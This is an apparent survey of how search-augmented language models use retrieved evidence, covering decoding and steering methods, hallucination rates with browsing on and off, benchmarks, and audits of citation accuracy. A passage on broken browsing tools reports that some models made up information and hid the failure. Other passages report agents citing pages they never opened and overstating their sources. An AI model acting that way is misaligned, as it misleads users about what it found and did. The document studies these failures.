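CAD adds only 18% to the token count because the run without evidence has a short input. The increase would be larger for long answers, since the model processes every new token twice.

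Accept-or-Repair, Lee and colleagues' own method, checks an answer before changing it. The model first answers normally, and software keeps the answer if the same words occur in the passage. Otherwise the model answers again from memory alone, to show which answer it remembers. It then tries again up to twice, once with CAD and once with a similar method that contrasts the normal prompt with an instruction to ignore the passage. The software rejects any attempt that repeats the remembered answer when the passage favours a different one.

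Most of Accept-or-Repair's advantage over CAD on ordinary passages comes from not changing correct answers. One passage said that the University of Connecticut's women's basketball team had "the two longest winning streaks", the longest being 111 games. When asked how many games in a row the team had won, the model correctly answered 111, but CAD changed this to "two". Across the ordinary passages, CAD spoiled 12.2% of the answers that had been right at first, while Accept-or-Repair spoiled 4 out of 24,639.

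Lee and colleagues also asked the model to check its own answers. When the model had given a remembered answer in place of the altered one, self-checking caught the error only slightly more than half the time, while word matching caught it 99.5% of the time. But word matching works only for short answers and single sentences that reuse the passage's wording. It would also accept 1928 as the bridge's opening date, because that year is on the page.

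### Steering attention and activations

Token scores come from a model's activations, the vectors in its layers. Anand, Somasundaram and colleagues (2026), in *ContextFocus*, change these vectors directly. They gave the model 1,501 questions, each once on its own and once with a passage and an instruction to use it. Averaging the difference in activations gave a steering vector v, which they add at one middle layer while the model writes:

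activation ← activation + m · v

The multiplier m sets the strength. The model runs only once per token, so the added cost is small.

The table shows how often Llama 3.1 8B gave the altered answer found in the passage. The special prompt asks about the passage as someone's opinion and tells the model to follow it. Context-DPO is the training method of Bi and colleagues.

| Method | One fact needed | Several steps, one altered fact | Several steps, several altered facts |
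|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary generation | 35.3% | 30.2% | 12.5% |
| Special prompt | 70.4% | 36.9% | 30.0% |
| Steering, m = 2 | 70.9% | 54.5% | 53.3% |
| Steering and special prompt | 77.5% | 48.9% | 48.6% |
| Context-DPO | 58.4% | 57.5% | 46.3% |
| Context-DPO and special prompt | 81.1% | 59.8% | 59.1% |

The prompt did as well as steering on questions about a single fact, and it works on any model. Steering was clearly better on questions that took several steps. Multipliers above 2 made the writing noticeably worse, partly by causing repetition.

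Some of the answers that steering "improved" were already sensible. When a passage said that the official language of France was Irish, the model without steering replied that it was actually French, while the model with steering answered Irish. The first reply is far more useful for a question about the real world.

Steering can also make a model use passages that don't answer the question. Goyal and Daumé (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, tested five steering methods on four small models. Llama 3.1 8B answered 49% of questions correctly with no passage and 46% with an irrelevant one, such as a passage naming the 1996 winner of the American college basketball championship when the question asked about 1994. Steering raised the model's use of relevant altered passages by 17 to 22 percentage points, but lowered its accuracy with irrelevant passages by 21 to 25.

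Accuracy without a passage hardly changed in most cases, so a developer who tested only that would have missed the damage. The damage occurred even though the steering examples included questions without passages to preserve the model's use of its memory. This is a serious weakness for an assistant that searches, because search results often contain a page about the right subject but the wrong year.

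Other methods adjust the model's attention or use it to guide decoding. *Focus Directions Make Your Language Models Pay More Attention to Relevant Contexts* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2025) identifies attention heads that control how much the model draws on relevant passages, and strengthens their effect. *COMPASS* (Sahay, Pandya and colleagues, 2025) monitors attention heads during generation and adjusts those that underuse the evidence, which cut the hallucination rate by 2.8 to 5.8 percentage points. *Dynamic Attention-Guided Context Decoding for Mitigating Context Faithfulness Hallucinations* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues) uses attention and the model's uncertainty to decide which token scores to change, which avoids CAD's second run.

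All these methods need access to token scores or activations, which companies often don't provide to outside developers. Tao and Agrawal found that GPT-5.2 also gave up correct answers when they added unhelpful passages, but they couldn't test NWCAD on it because they lacked this access. Most of the figures in this section therefore come from small open models. The leading models that Jeripity Venkata tested almost always followed a false statement even without these methods, so pushing them further towards the evidence might do more harm than good.

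### Checking sentences before the user sees them

For longer answers, developers can check each sentence and reject or rewrite those the evidence doesn't support. Self-RAG does this by comparing candidate sentences before it continues. Checking early keeps rejected sentences out of the model's input, so the model can't build on them later.

A simpler approach is to let the model finish a draft and then check it. *VeriCite* (2025) splits the draft into statements, uses an entailment model to judge whether the cited passages imply each statement, and discards the statements that fail. Bouke (2026), in *Sentence-Level Context Sensitivity as a Training-Free Detector of Unsupported Content*, uses the same contrast as CAD to find doubtful sentences, measuring how much less likely each sentence becomes when the sources are removed. Scoring each sentence separately detected unsupported content better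 than scoring the whole answer.

Deleting every doubtful statement can remove a lot of the answer. In *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), an automatic checker flagged 3,014 of the 7,926 claims in 916 answers.

| What happened to flagged claims | Claims left in the answers |
|---|---|
| Deleted | 62.0% |
| Replaced with source text where possible | 71.6% |
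| Rewritten, or replaced with source text, where possible | 79.3% |

In the third version, a model proposed 1,686 rewrites, but only 913 passed a final check. The system replaced another 459 claims with source text and deleted the remaining 1,642. The reader can therefore lose a true statement if a checker wrongly flags it, and any unsupported claim that the checker misses stays in place.

### What better use of the evidence cannot fix

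None of these methods can find missing evidence. If a page about a bridge doesn't affect the model's scores for the opening date, each token has the same score s with and without the page, and CAD returns

(1 + a) × s − a × s = s

The model then guesses from memory as before. In practice, even an irrelevant page shifts the scores a little, and CAD amplifies the shift. *Relevance-aware Multi-context Contrastive Decoding for Retrieval-augmented Visual Question Answering* (2026) found that a similar rule with a fixed strength became much less accurate as search results got worse. A sentence checker can remove the guess, but the assistant still has to search again or decline to answer.

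These methods can't reliably detect a false passage either. In Lee and colleagues' tests, one altered passage dated Irish independence to 1971. The model first answered 1922, and Accept-or-Repair changed this to 1971, which counted as a success. Lee and colleagues warn that an answer supported by a passage isn't necessarily true. *When Context Misleads* (2026) proposes a method meant to balance truth against adherence to the evidence. But without another source, any such method can check the passage only against the model's memory, which the passage may have been supposed to correct.

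A model that follows the evidence can still cite a passage it didn't use. CAD removes all the evidence at once, so the contrast doesn't show which of several pages supplied the date. The model generates the citation number like any other token, so it can take 1934 from the second page and cite the fourth. Bouke looks for the source of a sentence by removing one chunk of text at a time and seeing which removal makes the sentence least likely. This takes an extra run for each chunk, and it can fail when two pages give the same date, since removing either one leaves the other in place.

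## How much search reduces false answers

The simplest way to measure the effect of search is to give one model the same questions with its search tool on and off. DeepMind compared Sparrow with prompted Chinchilla and found that the share of true or mostly true replies rose from 63% to 82%, but the two models differed in training as well as in access to evidence. OpenAI has since published a cleaner test in a system card, the safety report that accompanies a new model.

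### The same model with browsing on and off

For its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI asked its models for detailed answers about broad concepts and about particular people or places (both from a test called LongFact), and for biographies of notable people (from FActScore). OpenAI's o3 then listed the factual claims in each answer and checked them on the web. The table brings together OpenAI's published results for browsing off and browsing on, and shows the percentage of claims that were wrong.

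| Model | Concepts: off | Concepts: on | People and places: off | People and places: on | Biographies: off | Biographies: on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Thinking | 1.1 | 0.7 | 1.4 | 0.8 | 3.7 | 1.0 |
| GPT-5 Thinking Nano | 0.9 | 0.9 | 3.1 | 1.9 | 7.8 | 2.1 |
| o3 | 5.9 | 4.5 | 7.9 | 5.1 | 24.2 | 5.7 |
| o4-mini | 2.3 | 3.1 | 9.6 | 4.1 | 37.7 | 5.1 |

On biographies, search lowered GPT-5 Thinking's error rate by

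(3.7 − 1.0) / 3.7 = 73%

The reduction was 43% for people and places and 36% for concepts. The other models also gained most on biographies, probably because a biography is full of dates and names that a model may have seen only a few times in pretraining. Textbooks and encyclopedias explain broad concepts repeatedly, so search has less to add. Search didn't help GPT-5 Thinking Nano, the smallest model, on concepts, and o4-mini made more errors on them with search than without it. OpenAI doesn't explain o4-mini's result, but the pages may have given it more details to get wrong.

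Better training reduced errors more than search did. GPT-5 Thinking without search was more accurate than o3 with search on all three tests. For concepts, search lowered o3's error rate by 24%. With browsing off for both models, GPT-5 Thinking's error rate was 81% lower than o3's.

### What the error rates leave out

These figures are shares of claims, so they also depend on how much a model writes. If GPT-5 Thinking made twice as many claims per biography when it could search, the number of errors per biography would fall by 46%, not 73%. OpenAI doesn't give the number of claims for these tests.

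Small error rates also add up in long answers. Suppose a biography contains 50 claims and each has the same independent chance of being wrong. At 3.7% per claim, 85% of biographies would contain at least one error, and at 1.0%, about 39% would.

A model can choose which facts to mention in a long answer, but a short question requires one particular fact. On SimpleQA without web access, GPT-5 Thinking got 40% of the questions wrong, compared with 1% to 4% of its claims in long answers. Citations also require exact details. In a *Nature* article excerpted in Human Progress' *OpenAI's GPT-5 hallucinates less than previous models do*, the AI researcher Akari Asai reports that GPT-5 got 39% of citations wrong without internet access. GPT-4o fabricated or muddled about twice as many.

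The grader is another source of uncertainty. In a separate test on real ChatGPT prompts, OpenAI used a similar grader with web access, and people who checked its verdicts agreed with it 75% of the time. OpenAI reviewed the disagreements and concluded that the grader had usually found a real error. Still, a difference as small as 0.7% against 1.1% could be partly due to grading mistakes. A grader with web access may also accept a false claim if it checks the claim against the same page where the model found it.

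Error rates were higher on the real prompts than on the public tests. With browsing on, OpenAI found errors in 4.5% of GPT-5 Thinking's claims and 12.7% of o3's. At least one major error appeared in 4.8% of GPT-5 Thinking's responses and 22.0% of o3's. OpenAI didn't publish results for this test with browsing off, so these figures can't show how much search contributed.

### Results for newer models

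Later reports contain less information about search. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that GPT-5.2 Thinking, with browsing on, had a hallucination rate below 1% in five areas, including law, finance and current events.

The hallucination section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) doesn't compare results with and without browsing. OpenAI tested Astra on ChatGPT conversations in which users had flagged factual errors by earlier models. It found that Astra made substantially fewer errors than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but warns that error rates on such conversations are much higher than in normal use. In Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026), Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy said that the card doesn't always explain its evaluations properly.

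In Anthropic's tests on factual questions without search, Claude Mythos 5.1 declined to answer less often than Mythos 5 and gave both more right answers and more wrong ones. Its net score was slightly lower, though within the margin of error. Measuring how many of the wrong answers a search would have prevented requires a matching test with search.

### Testing memory, search and adherence separately

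Google's FACTS tests measure several abilities one at a time. Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *The FACTS Leaderboard*, describe three that bear on grounding:

- **Parametric** has 2,104 short factual questions that the model answers from memory. Wikipedia contains every answer, but five open models all failed to give it.
- **Search** has 1,884 questions, many of which take several steps. Every model uses the same search engine.
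- **Grounding** gives the model a document of up to 32,000 tokens and asks for a long answer based only on that document. One unsupported claim makes the whole answer fail, and so does avoiding the question.

Gemini models compare the answers in the first two tests with reference answers. For Grounding, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 both judge each answer, which reduces the effect of a model favouring its own writing. The table gives scores from December 2025 and leaves out a fourth test, on images. Wrong answers are calculated by subtracting right and declined answers from the total.

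| Model | Memory: right | Memory: wrong | Memory: declined | Search: right | Search: wrong | Search: declined | Grounding: passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.4% | 22.2% | 1.4% | 83.8% | 11.8% | 4.4% | 69.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.2% | 34.9% | 1.9% | 63.9% | 23.5% | 12.6% | 74.2% |
| GPT-5 | 55.7% | 31.0% | 13.3% | 77.7% | 13.2% | 9.1% | 69.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.5% | 55.5% | 14.0% | 73.2% | 9.9% | 16.9% | 62.1% |

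By March 2026, according to Mikhail Doroshenko's newsletter, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had reached 78.9% on Parametric and 85.6% on Search.

The two columns use different questions, so the difference between them doesn't measure the effect of search. The Search set also leaves out questions that Gemini 2.5 Flash could answer from memory. Still, comparing the models suggests that a search tool makes up for much of what a model hasn't memorised. Claude Opus 4.5 scored by far the lowest of the four from memory, 46 points behind Gemini 3 Pro, but with search it was only 11 points behind and gave the fewest wrong answers.

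Knowing more doesn't make a model better at keeping to a document. Gemini 3 Pro clearly beat Gemini 2.5 Pro on memory and search but scored about five points lower on Grounding. The Grounding scores need some caution, though, because the two judges matched the human verdict only 76% and 72% of the time on 320 answers that people had also rated. People had accepted about 80% of those answers, so a judge that accepted everything would have matched them more often. Cheng and colleagues chose these judges because they were better at catching unsupported answers, all of which such a judge would miss.

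### Where the remaining errors come from

An assistant with search can still be wrong because it didn't find the right page, misread the page it found, or added something from memory. In the invented bridges example, most of the remaining errors came from failed searches, but real tests seldom record enough to calculate how many errors came from each cause.

In the FACTS results, GPT-5 with search did not correctly answer 22.3% of the questions. It declined about two-fifths of these and answered the rest wrongly. Claude Opus 4.5 declined nearly two-thirds of the questions it did not answer correctly, and Gemini 3 Pro about a quarter. In most of the declined cases, the model probably recognised that its search had failed. The wrong answers could have any of the three causes, since the published scores don't show which pages the models had read.

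OpenAI has tested what models do when search fails completely by breaking the browsing tool. On questions that required browsing, o3 gave deceptive answers 61% of the time, for example by making up information it should have looked up. GPT-5 Thinking did so 11% of the time. OpenAI had trained it on tasks with disabled or faulty tools and rewarded it for admitting that it couldn't finish. The rate for GPT-5.2 Thinking was 9.1%, according to OpenAI. In a similar test with no search tool available, GPT-5.6 Sol failed to mention the missing tool ten times as often as GPT-6 Astra did.

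Failure is probably easier to notice in these tests than usual, because a broken tool returns an error. Chandradevan and colleagues found that models decline to answer far more often when a tool reports failure than when it returns irrelevant pages.

Strict format requirements can also push a model to guess. OpenAI asked models questions about charts with the images removed. GPT-5.2 Thinking answered anyway 88.8% of the time when the prompt had strict output requirements, such as giving only an integer, and 54% of the time when the requirements were looser. The rate for GPT-5.1 Thinking was about 34% in both cases. An assistant whose search has failed could similarly guess when filling in a form that accepts only a date.

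The Grounding test rules out retrieval failure because the document is always in the input. About three in ten of Gemini 3 Pro's answers still failed because the model misread the document, added claims from memory or didn't properly answer the question. The score doesn't separate these causes, and the few WebGPT errors that Chen and colleagues sorted by hand are too old to show how common each cause is in current assistants.

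Developers could sort the errors by cause if they saved every page the model retrieved. If none of the pages contains the right answer, retrieval failed. If one does, a checker can look for the wrong answer in the pages. A wrong answer that appears in none of them probably came from memory or faulty reasoning, while one that does appear suggests that the model picked out the wrong detail or relied on the wrong page. Some errors would fall into more than one category, since a model often answers from memory because its search has failed.

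### Obscure subjects

Search should help most with obscure facts, but only if the model can find them. About half of the FACTS Search questions describe a little-known Wikipedia subject instead of naming it. One question is in which month of 2017 the European Medicines Agency gave a special designation to a drug identified only by its database number. When Google's researchers first tried questions of this kind, the Gemini models of the time got 30% right without search and 38% with it, so search removed only about 11% of the failures.

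Newer models do much better. Gemini 3 Pro scored 83.8% overall, so it must have answered at least two-thirds of these questions correctly, even if it got all the other questions in the test right. The early result seems to reflect poor searching more than a lack of pages to find.

### Legal research

Legal questions are harder because the answer often depends on several documents and on whether they still apply. A search can return a court decision that matches the question's wording but comes from another jurisdiction or has since been overturned by a higher court.

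In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) put about 200 legal questions to LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters research tools that search legal databases before answering. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it was false or cited a source that didn't support it. The tools hallucinated on 17% to 33% of the questions, compared with 43% for GPT-4 working without such a database. The best tools therefore had about 60% fewer hallucinations than GPT-4, and the worst had about a quarter fewer. The tools also differed from GPT-4 in other ways, so this isn't a strict test of search.

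OpenAI's error rate of less than 1% for GPT-5.2 on legal and regulatory prompts is far lower than the rates Magesh and colleagues found for products from 2024, but the two aren't directly comparable. OpenAI counted individual claims in answers to ordinary ChatGPT prompts, while Magesh and colleagues counted whole answers to questions that were often designed to be difficult. If 1% of claims were wrong, independently of each other, an answer with 20 claims would have an 18% chance of containing an error. Newer tools are probably more accurate, but the two results don't show by how much.

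### Questions with false premises

When a question contains a false premise, a search can return plenty of relevant text that never mentions the mistake. Magesh and colleagues asked why Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg dissented in *Obergefell v. Hodges*, the decision that legalised same-sex marriage throughout the United States. Thomson Reuters's Ask Practical Law AI answered as if she had dissented, although she had joined the majority.

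Xie and colleagues' study of over-searching found that search can also make models slightly less likely to decline unanswerable questions. Better models still fail to decline many such questions. On AbstentionBench, a set of questions that are unanswerable or lack necessary details, GPT-5 Thinking recognised 53% of the cases where it should have declined, up from 44% for o3. OpenAI doesn't report whether browsing changed these results.

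### Search and the original knowledge gap

The comparisons with browsing on and off measure how much current models benefit from looking things up, not how much of their guessing comes from imitating people who knew more. OpenAI trains its reasoning models through reinforcement learning. Its training data also includes material from human trainers, but the system cards don't give the share made up of demonstrations. When GPT-5 Thinking gets a date wrong without search, it may have learned to guess from human answers, from rewards that favoured guessing, or from pretraining. Finding the right page can correct the date whichever of these led to the guess.

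To test directly whether including evidence in training examples reduces guessing, researchers would need to fine-tune two copies of the same pretrained model on the same human answers, showing only one copy the evidence the writers used. They would then test both copies on unfamiliar questions with the right page, with irrelevant pages and with no pages. If the copies guessed equally often whenever the right page was missing, training with evidence would not have reduced guessing. RAFT's experiments come close to this design, but they measure right answers rather than how often the model guesses when it should decline.

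## Whether cited passages support the statements they are attached to

An assistant can find the right page and still cite it for something the page doesn't contain. Error rates don't show how often this happens, because a statement can be true even if the cited page doesn't support it. Researchers therefore measure support separately, by comparing each statement with the pages cited for it.

### The "according to" test

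Much of this work uses a standard called "attributable to identified sources", which Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021) set out in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*. Under it, a passage P supports a statement s if an ordinary listener would agree with the statement "According to P, s."

In one example of the test, a passage gives the musician George Harrison's date of birth, 25 February 1943, and dates his first solo album to November 1968. The statement that Harrison was 25 when the album came out passes because a listener can work out his age from the dates, although the passage never mentions it. "He was 25 years old" is unclear by itself, so raters first read it with the rest of the conversation and decide whether they understand it. They see the source only after that. They accept an answer only if the source supports all of it, so an answer fails if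 it changes a small detail or leaves something out in a misleading way.

People don't always agree on whether a passage supports a statement. Pairs of trained raters agreed on 88% to 92% of support judgements. When two of the researchers judged a sample, the raters matched them 86% of the time on news summaries and 78% on conversational answers. The researchers tended to be stricter. For example, they rejected an answer saying that John Mayer had created a charitable fund, because the matching sentence in the passage gave only the surname.

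Human writers often go beyond their sources. Dziri and colleagues found this in conversations. It also happens in news, where articles fully supported only 54% of the highlights journalists wrote for them, compared with 87% to 99% of the summaries from three models.

### Citation recall and precision

Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, used this test to define citation recall and precision exactly:

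citation recall = statements fully supported by their citations / all statements about the outside world

citation precision = citations that support their statement / all citations

A citation that supports only part of a statement counts towards precision in one case: the statement's citations support it fully together, and none of them does so alone. Here is a short invented answer about a bridge, with three cited pages:

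| Sentence | Cited pages | Fully supported? | Citations that count |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bridge opened in 1934. | A gives the date; B gives only the length | Yes | 1 of 2 |
| It is 210 metres long and has two lanes. | B gives the length; C gives the lanes | Yes, by both together | 2 of 2 |
| Engineers strengthened it in the 1970s to carry heavier lorries. | C mentions the work but not the reason | No | 0 of 1 |
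| It was the first steel bridge in the region. | None | No | – |

Recall is 2/4, or 50%, and precision is 3/5, or 60%. An assistant could raise its recall by citing every page it found after every sentence, but its precision would fall sharply.

Other researchers define precision differently. *DEEPRUBRIC* counts a citation if it supports some key points of the statement, which would raise the precision of this answer to 80%. If each page had to fully support the statement on its own, precision would be 20%. The judge in *InsightRAG* (2026) follows a rule close to Liu and colleagues' but is usually given only the title or web address of a cited work, so it can't check what the work contains. Precision figures from different papers are therefore often not comparable.

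### How well automatic judges agree with people

Checking thousands of citations by hand is expensive, so most audits use an automatic judge, either a small model trained for the task or a general-purpose AI assistant given written instructions.

Automated judges' agreement with people is good but not close to perfect. The judge in *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* (2024) agreed with the consensus of three physicians 88% of the time. In *DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), the correlation between the judge and human raters was only 0.62, where 1 would be perfect.

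Even a fairly accurate judge can distort the result if most of its mistakes go the same way. Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Citation Matter?*, compared their judge with people on 100 statements. People accepted 67 of them. The judge accepted 51 of those 67, plus 3 of the 33 that people had rejected. In the full audit, it accepted 47.1% of cited statements. If its error rates were the same there, the true share p satisfies

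0.471 = p · (51/67) + (1 − p) · (3/33)

which gives p = 0.567. The judge agreed with people 81% of the time, yet it understated support by almost ten percentage points. With only 100 statements to estimate its error rates, the true figure could be anywhere from 45% to 69%.

Judges also fail when they don't have the whole source. About 15% of the web addresses in *DeepTRACE* returned no readable page. Judging some statements also takes background knowledge. Rashkin and colleagues give the example of a passage listing the running times of three films, paired with the statement that the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy lasts 558 minutes. To accept the statement, a judge has to add the times and know that these films make up the trilogy.

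### Audits of search products

In early 2023, Liu and colleagues had people check four search assistants' answers to 1,450 questions. On average, citations fully supported 51.5% of sentences (recall), and 74.5% of citations supported their sentence (precision). Recall ranged from 11.1% for YouChat to 68.7% for Perplexity, and precision from 63.6% for YouChat to 89.5% for Bing Chat.

Raters found YouChat's answers the most useful and Bing Chat's the least, although Bing Chat had the highest precision and YouChat the lowest. With only four systems, this could be chance, but Liu and colleagues plausibly suggest it happened because Bing Chat often copied its sources closely, which makes a citation accurate even when the copied text doesn't answer the question. For example, when asked whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society, Bing Chat copied statements about biological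 evolution.

Medical answers showed similar problems. *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes SourceCheckup, a system that writes medical questions, splits each answer into statements and checks every statement against the answer's sources. An early version tested five models on 1,200 questions, according to Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI).

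In the published results, between 50% and 90% of answers, depending on the model, were not fully supported by the passages they cited. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of statements were unsupported, and nearly half of answers were not fully supported. The unsupported statements were probably concentrated in certain answers, perhaps those where the search had found little. If they had been spread at random, 83% of answers with five statements would have contained at least one.

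The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, and the BBC had professional journalists assess AI assistants' answers about the news. The EBU (2025) reported that 31% of answers had serious sourcing problems, such as missing, misleading or incorrect attributions, and 20% had major accuracy problems. According to Search Engine Journal, the main comparison covered 2,709 answers, and sourcing problems appeared in 72% of Gemini's answers and in fewer than 25% of each other assistant's, so Gemini raised the overall rate considerably.

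Two audits from 2026 examined AI Overviews, the answers that Google's Gemini writes above ordinary search results. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, split answers to trending searches into 98,020 small claims and found that the cited pages failed to support 11.0% of them. Agnoli and colleagues used 3,611 health questions and found that, even after their correction, the cited pages failed to support about 43% of cited statements. Of all statements, 20.8% were factual claims without a citation. Counting those as unsupported gives a recall of roughly 40%, excluding statements whose cited pages couldn't be read.

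Harder questions explain little of the gap between 11% and 43%. In the health audit, the uncorrected support rate fell only from 52% on the simplest questions to 46% on the most complex. The choice of judge may matter more, and so may the size of the unit judged, because a sentence with several claims has more chances to include an unsupported one. If 11% of claims lacked support, independently of each other, about 30% of sentences with three claims would contain at least one unsupported claim.

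### Audits of research agents

Research agents write long reports, which give them more chances to cite badly. In August 2025, Narayanan Venkit and colleagues put 303 questions to nine systems, including ordinary search assistants. For every answer, they built one grid showing which sources each statement cited and another showing which sources supported it. Comparing the grids reveals citations that don't support their statements, as well as cases where the assistant listed a supporting source but cited a different one.

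GPT-5's research mode did best. It listed no supporting source for 12.5% of its relevant statements, and 79.1% of its citations were accurate. Perplexity's research mode listed no supporting source for 97.5% of its relevant statements, yet 58.0% of its citations were accurate. These two figures are hard to reconcile. Perplexity made about six citations per answer, so roughly three or four should have been accurate, and more of its statements should have had support. The paper also gives two figures for Gemini's citation accuracy, 50.3% and 40.3%. These inconsistencies and the judge's modest agreement with people make the exact percentages doubtful.

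In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models as research agents. For each citation, they checked whether the link worked, whether the page was on topic and whether it supported the facts in the sentence. Among the leading companies' models, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% of pages were on topic, but the pages supported the facts in only 39% to 77% of checks. Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest score and GPT-5 Mini the lowest.

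They also varied how many tool calls, such as searches, two agents could make:

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4: facts supported | Claude Opus 4.6: facts supported |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

The shares of working links and relevant pages stayed above 92% throughout. Onweller and colleagues conclude that too much material overwhelms the models, but part of the drop may come from their method. They apply a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it, and they check each cited page separately. A sentence that correctly combines two pages can so fail both checks, and agents that read more probably write more such sentences.

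### Invented sources

In the worst case, the cited source doesn't exist. The model has guessed a plausible title or web address, as it might guess the date a bridge opened. The statement has no evidence behind it, but its link or footnote looks the same as one attached to a well-sourced statement.

Stanford HAI reports that four of the five models in the early SourceCheckup test produced many invalid web addresses, and that the problem went away in the model that searched before answering. However, the later *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports that 3% to 13% of addresses were fabricated. Software can detect many of these by opening every link, although a dead link may also be the old address of a real page that has moved.

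### Real sources that don't mention the claim

A working link to a relevant page can make a statement convincing even when the page doesn't support it. In one health answer that Agnoli and colleagues checked, Google's AI Overview told a parent to keep a child awake after a bump on the head, but none of the cited pages contained that instruction. The answer may have come from the model's pretraining, with the citations added to it. The next section covers the separate question of whether a cited page influenced an answer.

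Of the claims Xu and colleagues examined, 7.0% did not appear in the text they could retrieve from the cited pages, and 4.1% conflicted with it. A reader who opens the link and sees the right subject may not notice that the claim is missing. Some automatic checks have the same weakness if used alone. The first stage of the check in *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) passes any claim with a real, on-topic citation, and later stages check for exaggeration.

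### Claims stronger than their sources

Sometimes the sources support part of a claim, but the model adds certainty or breadth that they lack. Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026) call this smoothing in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*. In one of their examples, a report included the claim that a way of training models across several institutions "fundamentally resolves" the problem of differences in their data while "strictly preserving" privacy. The cited work showed that the method reduces the problem, that large differences still hurt performance, and that attacks on privacy remain possible.

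A judge that checks each citation separately can miss qualifications in other documents. Singha Roy and colleagues therefore extract a report's main conclusions and search all its cited documents twice, once for evidence that supports each conclusion and once for evidence that limits or contradicts it. A judge then scores how much the conclusion smooths over the limiting or contradicting evidence, from 1 (not at all) to 5.

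Across seven systems and four sets of questions, at least 22% of conclusions scored 3 or more, which the researchers treat as materially misleading. Gemini Deep Research was worst, at 85% to 93%. The scores are partly a matter of opinion, as two people gave the same score only 58% of the time. One of them scored 3 or more on only 62% of the conclusions the judge had scored that high.

The agents had often not opened the pages they cited. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna opened 19% of them and Claude Sonnet 5 only 2%, with Luna relying almost entirely on short extracts in the search results. A qualification further down the page was then never in the model's input. The researchers had both models write their reports again, with the full documents, with instructions to match each claim to its evidence, or with both:

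| What the model received | GPT-5.6 Luna: scores of 3 or more | Claude Sonnet 5: scores of 3 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web search | 29% | 61% |
| Web search and instructions | 26% | 44% |
| Full documents | 23% | 51% |
| Full documents and instructions | 12% | 25% |

Smoothing fell by more than half when the input included the evidence and the instructions said to be careful, but neither was enough by itself.

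### Sentences that are only partly supported

A single sentence can combine a supported claim with an unsupported one. Liu and colleagues give the example of an answer saying that the James Webb Space Telescope had taken the first direct image of a planet outside the solar system and had photographed the Pillars of Creation, a star-forming region. One cited page covered the Pillars of Creation. The other reported that the telescope had confirmed its first planet outside the solar system, not that it had photographed one. A reader who checks the second claim and finds it correct has some reason to trust the first, so the good citation makes the unsupported claim more credible. In the invented bridge answer, page C does the same for the claim about heavier lorries. Citing each claim separately would show which one lacks support.

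A citation can fail to support a claim even when the model had evidence for it. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) traced claims that their own citations didn't support. Some were supported by a page cited elsewhere in the answer, and others by search results that the assistant never cited. The rest had no support in anything the search returned and may have come from memory. A wrong citation still leaves the reader unable to check the claim, but citing the right page fixes it, while a claim from memory needs new evidence or must be removed.

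## Whether the cited passage is what produced the answer

A passage can support a statement without having influenced it. Suppose someone asks a search assistant for the capital of Germany. The model learned the answer in pretraining, but it finds a page in the search results that says "The capital of Germany is Berlin" and cites it. The citation is accurate and will pass any check of whether the page supports the answer, but the model would have written "Berlin" whatever the search returned.

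In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) use this example to separate support from citation faithfulness. They call a citation faithful only if the cited document supports the statement and also helped cause it. They call citing after the fact post-rationalization. A model that picks its citations by matching words might also cite a page about Berlin's nightlife, and a reader could notice that mistake. When the page agrees with the model's memory, a reader can't detect post-rationalization from the text, because a model that had read the answer on the page would have written the same thing. Menick and colleagues did not try to rule this out in GopherCite, which writes its answer before it picks a quote.

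### Removing, altering and planting

Since the finished text can't settle the question, researchers change the model's input and see what happens to the answer and the citation.

| Test | What the researchers change | Result that suggests an unfaithful citation |
|---|---|---|
| Removal | They delete the cited passage | The model gives the same answer |
| Alteration | They replace a fact in the passages with a false one | The model repeats the original fact and still cites a passage |
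| Planting | They copy words from the answer into a passage that doesn't support it | The model cites that passage |

The simplest test is to remove the cited passage and see whether the answer changes, but an unchanged answer is hard to interpret. Suppose a page gives 1934 as the year a bridge opened, and the model answers 1934 with a probability of 0.98 when the page is in its input. If the bridge is obscure, deleting the page might lower the probability to 0.10, which shows that the answer depended on the page. If the bridge is famous, the probability might fall only to 0.95, but the model may still have copied the date from the page, because its memory and the page were each enough to produce it.

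*ProvenAI* (2026) reports a case in which removal tests and citations disagreed. A model correctly answered that Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood had the same nationality, and it cited only the two right documents out of ten. When the documents were deleted one at a time, one of the two cited documents turned out to have little influence, while removing any one of seven uncited documents changed the answer or its citations. The model may already have learned one man's nationality in training. This is a single case, and a change in the citations doesn't show that a document supplied a fact.

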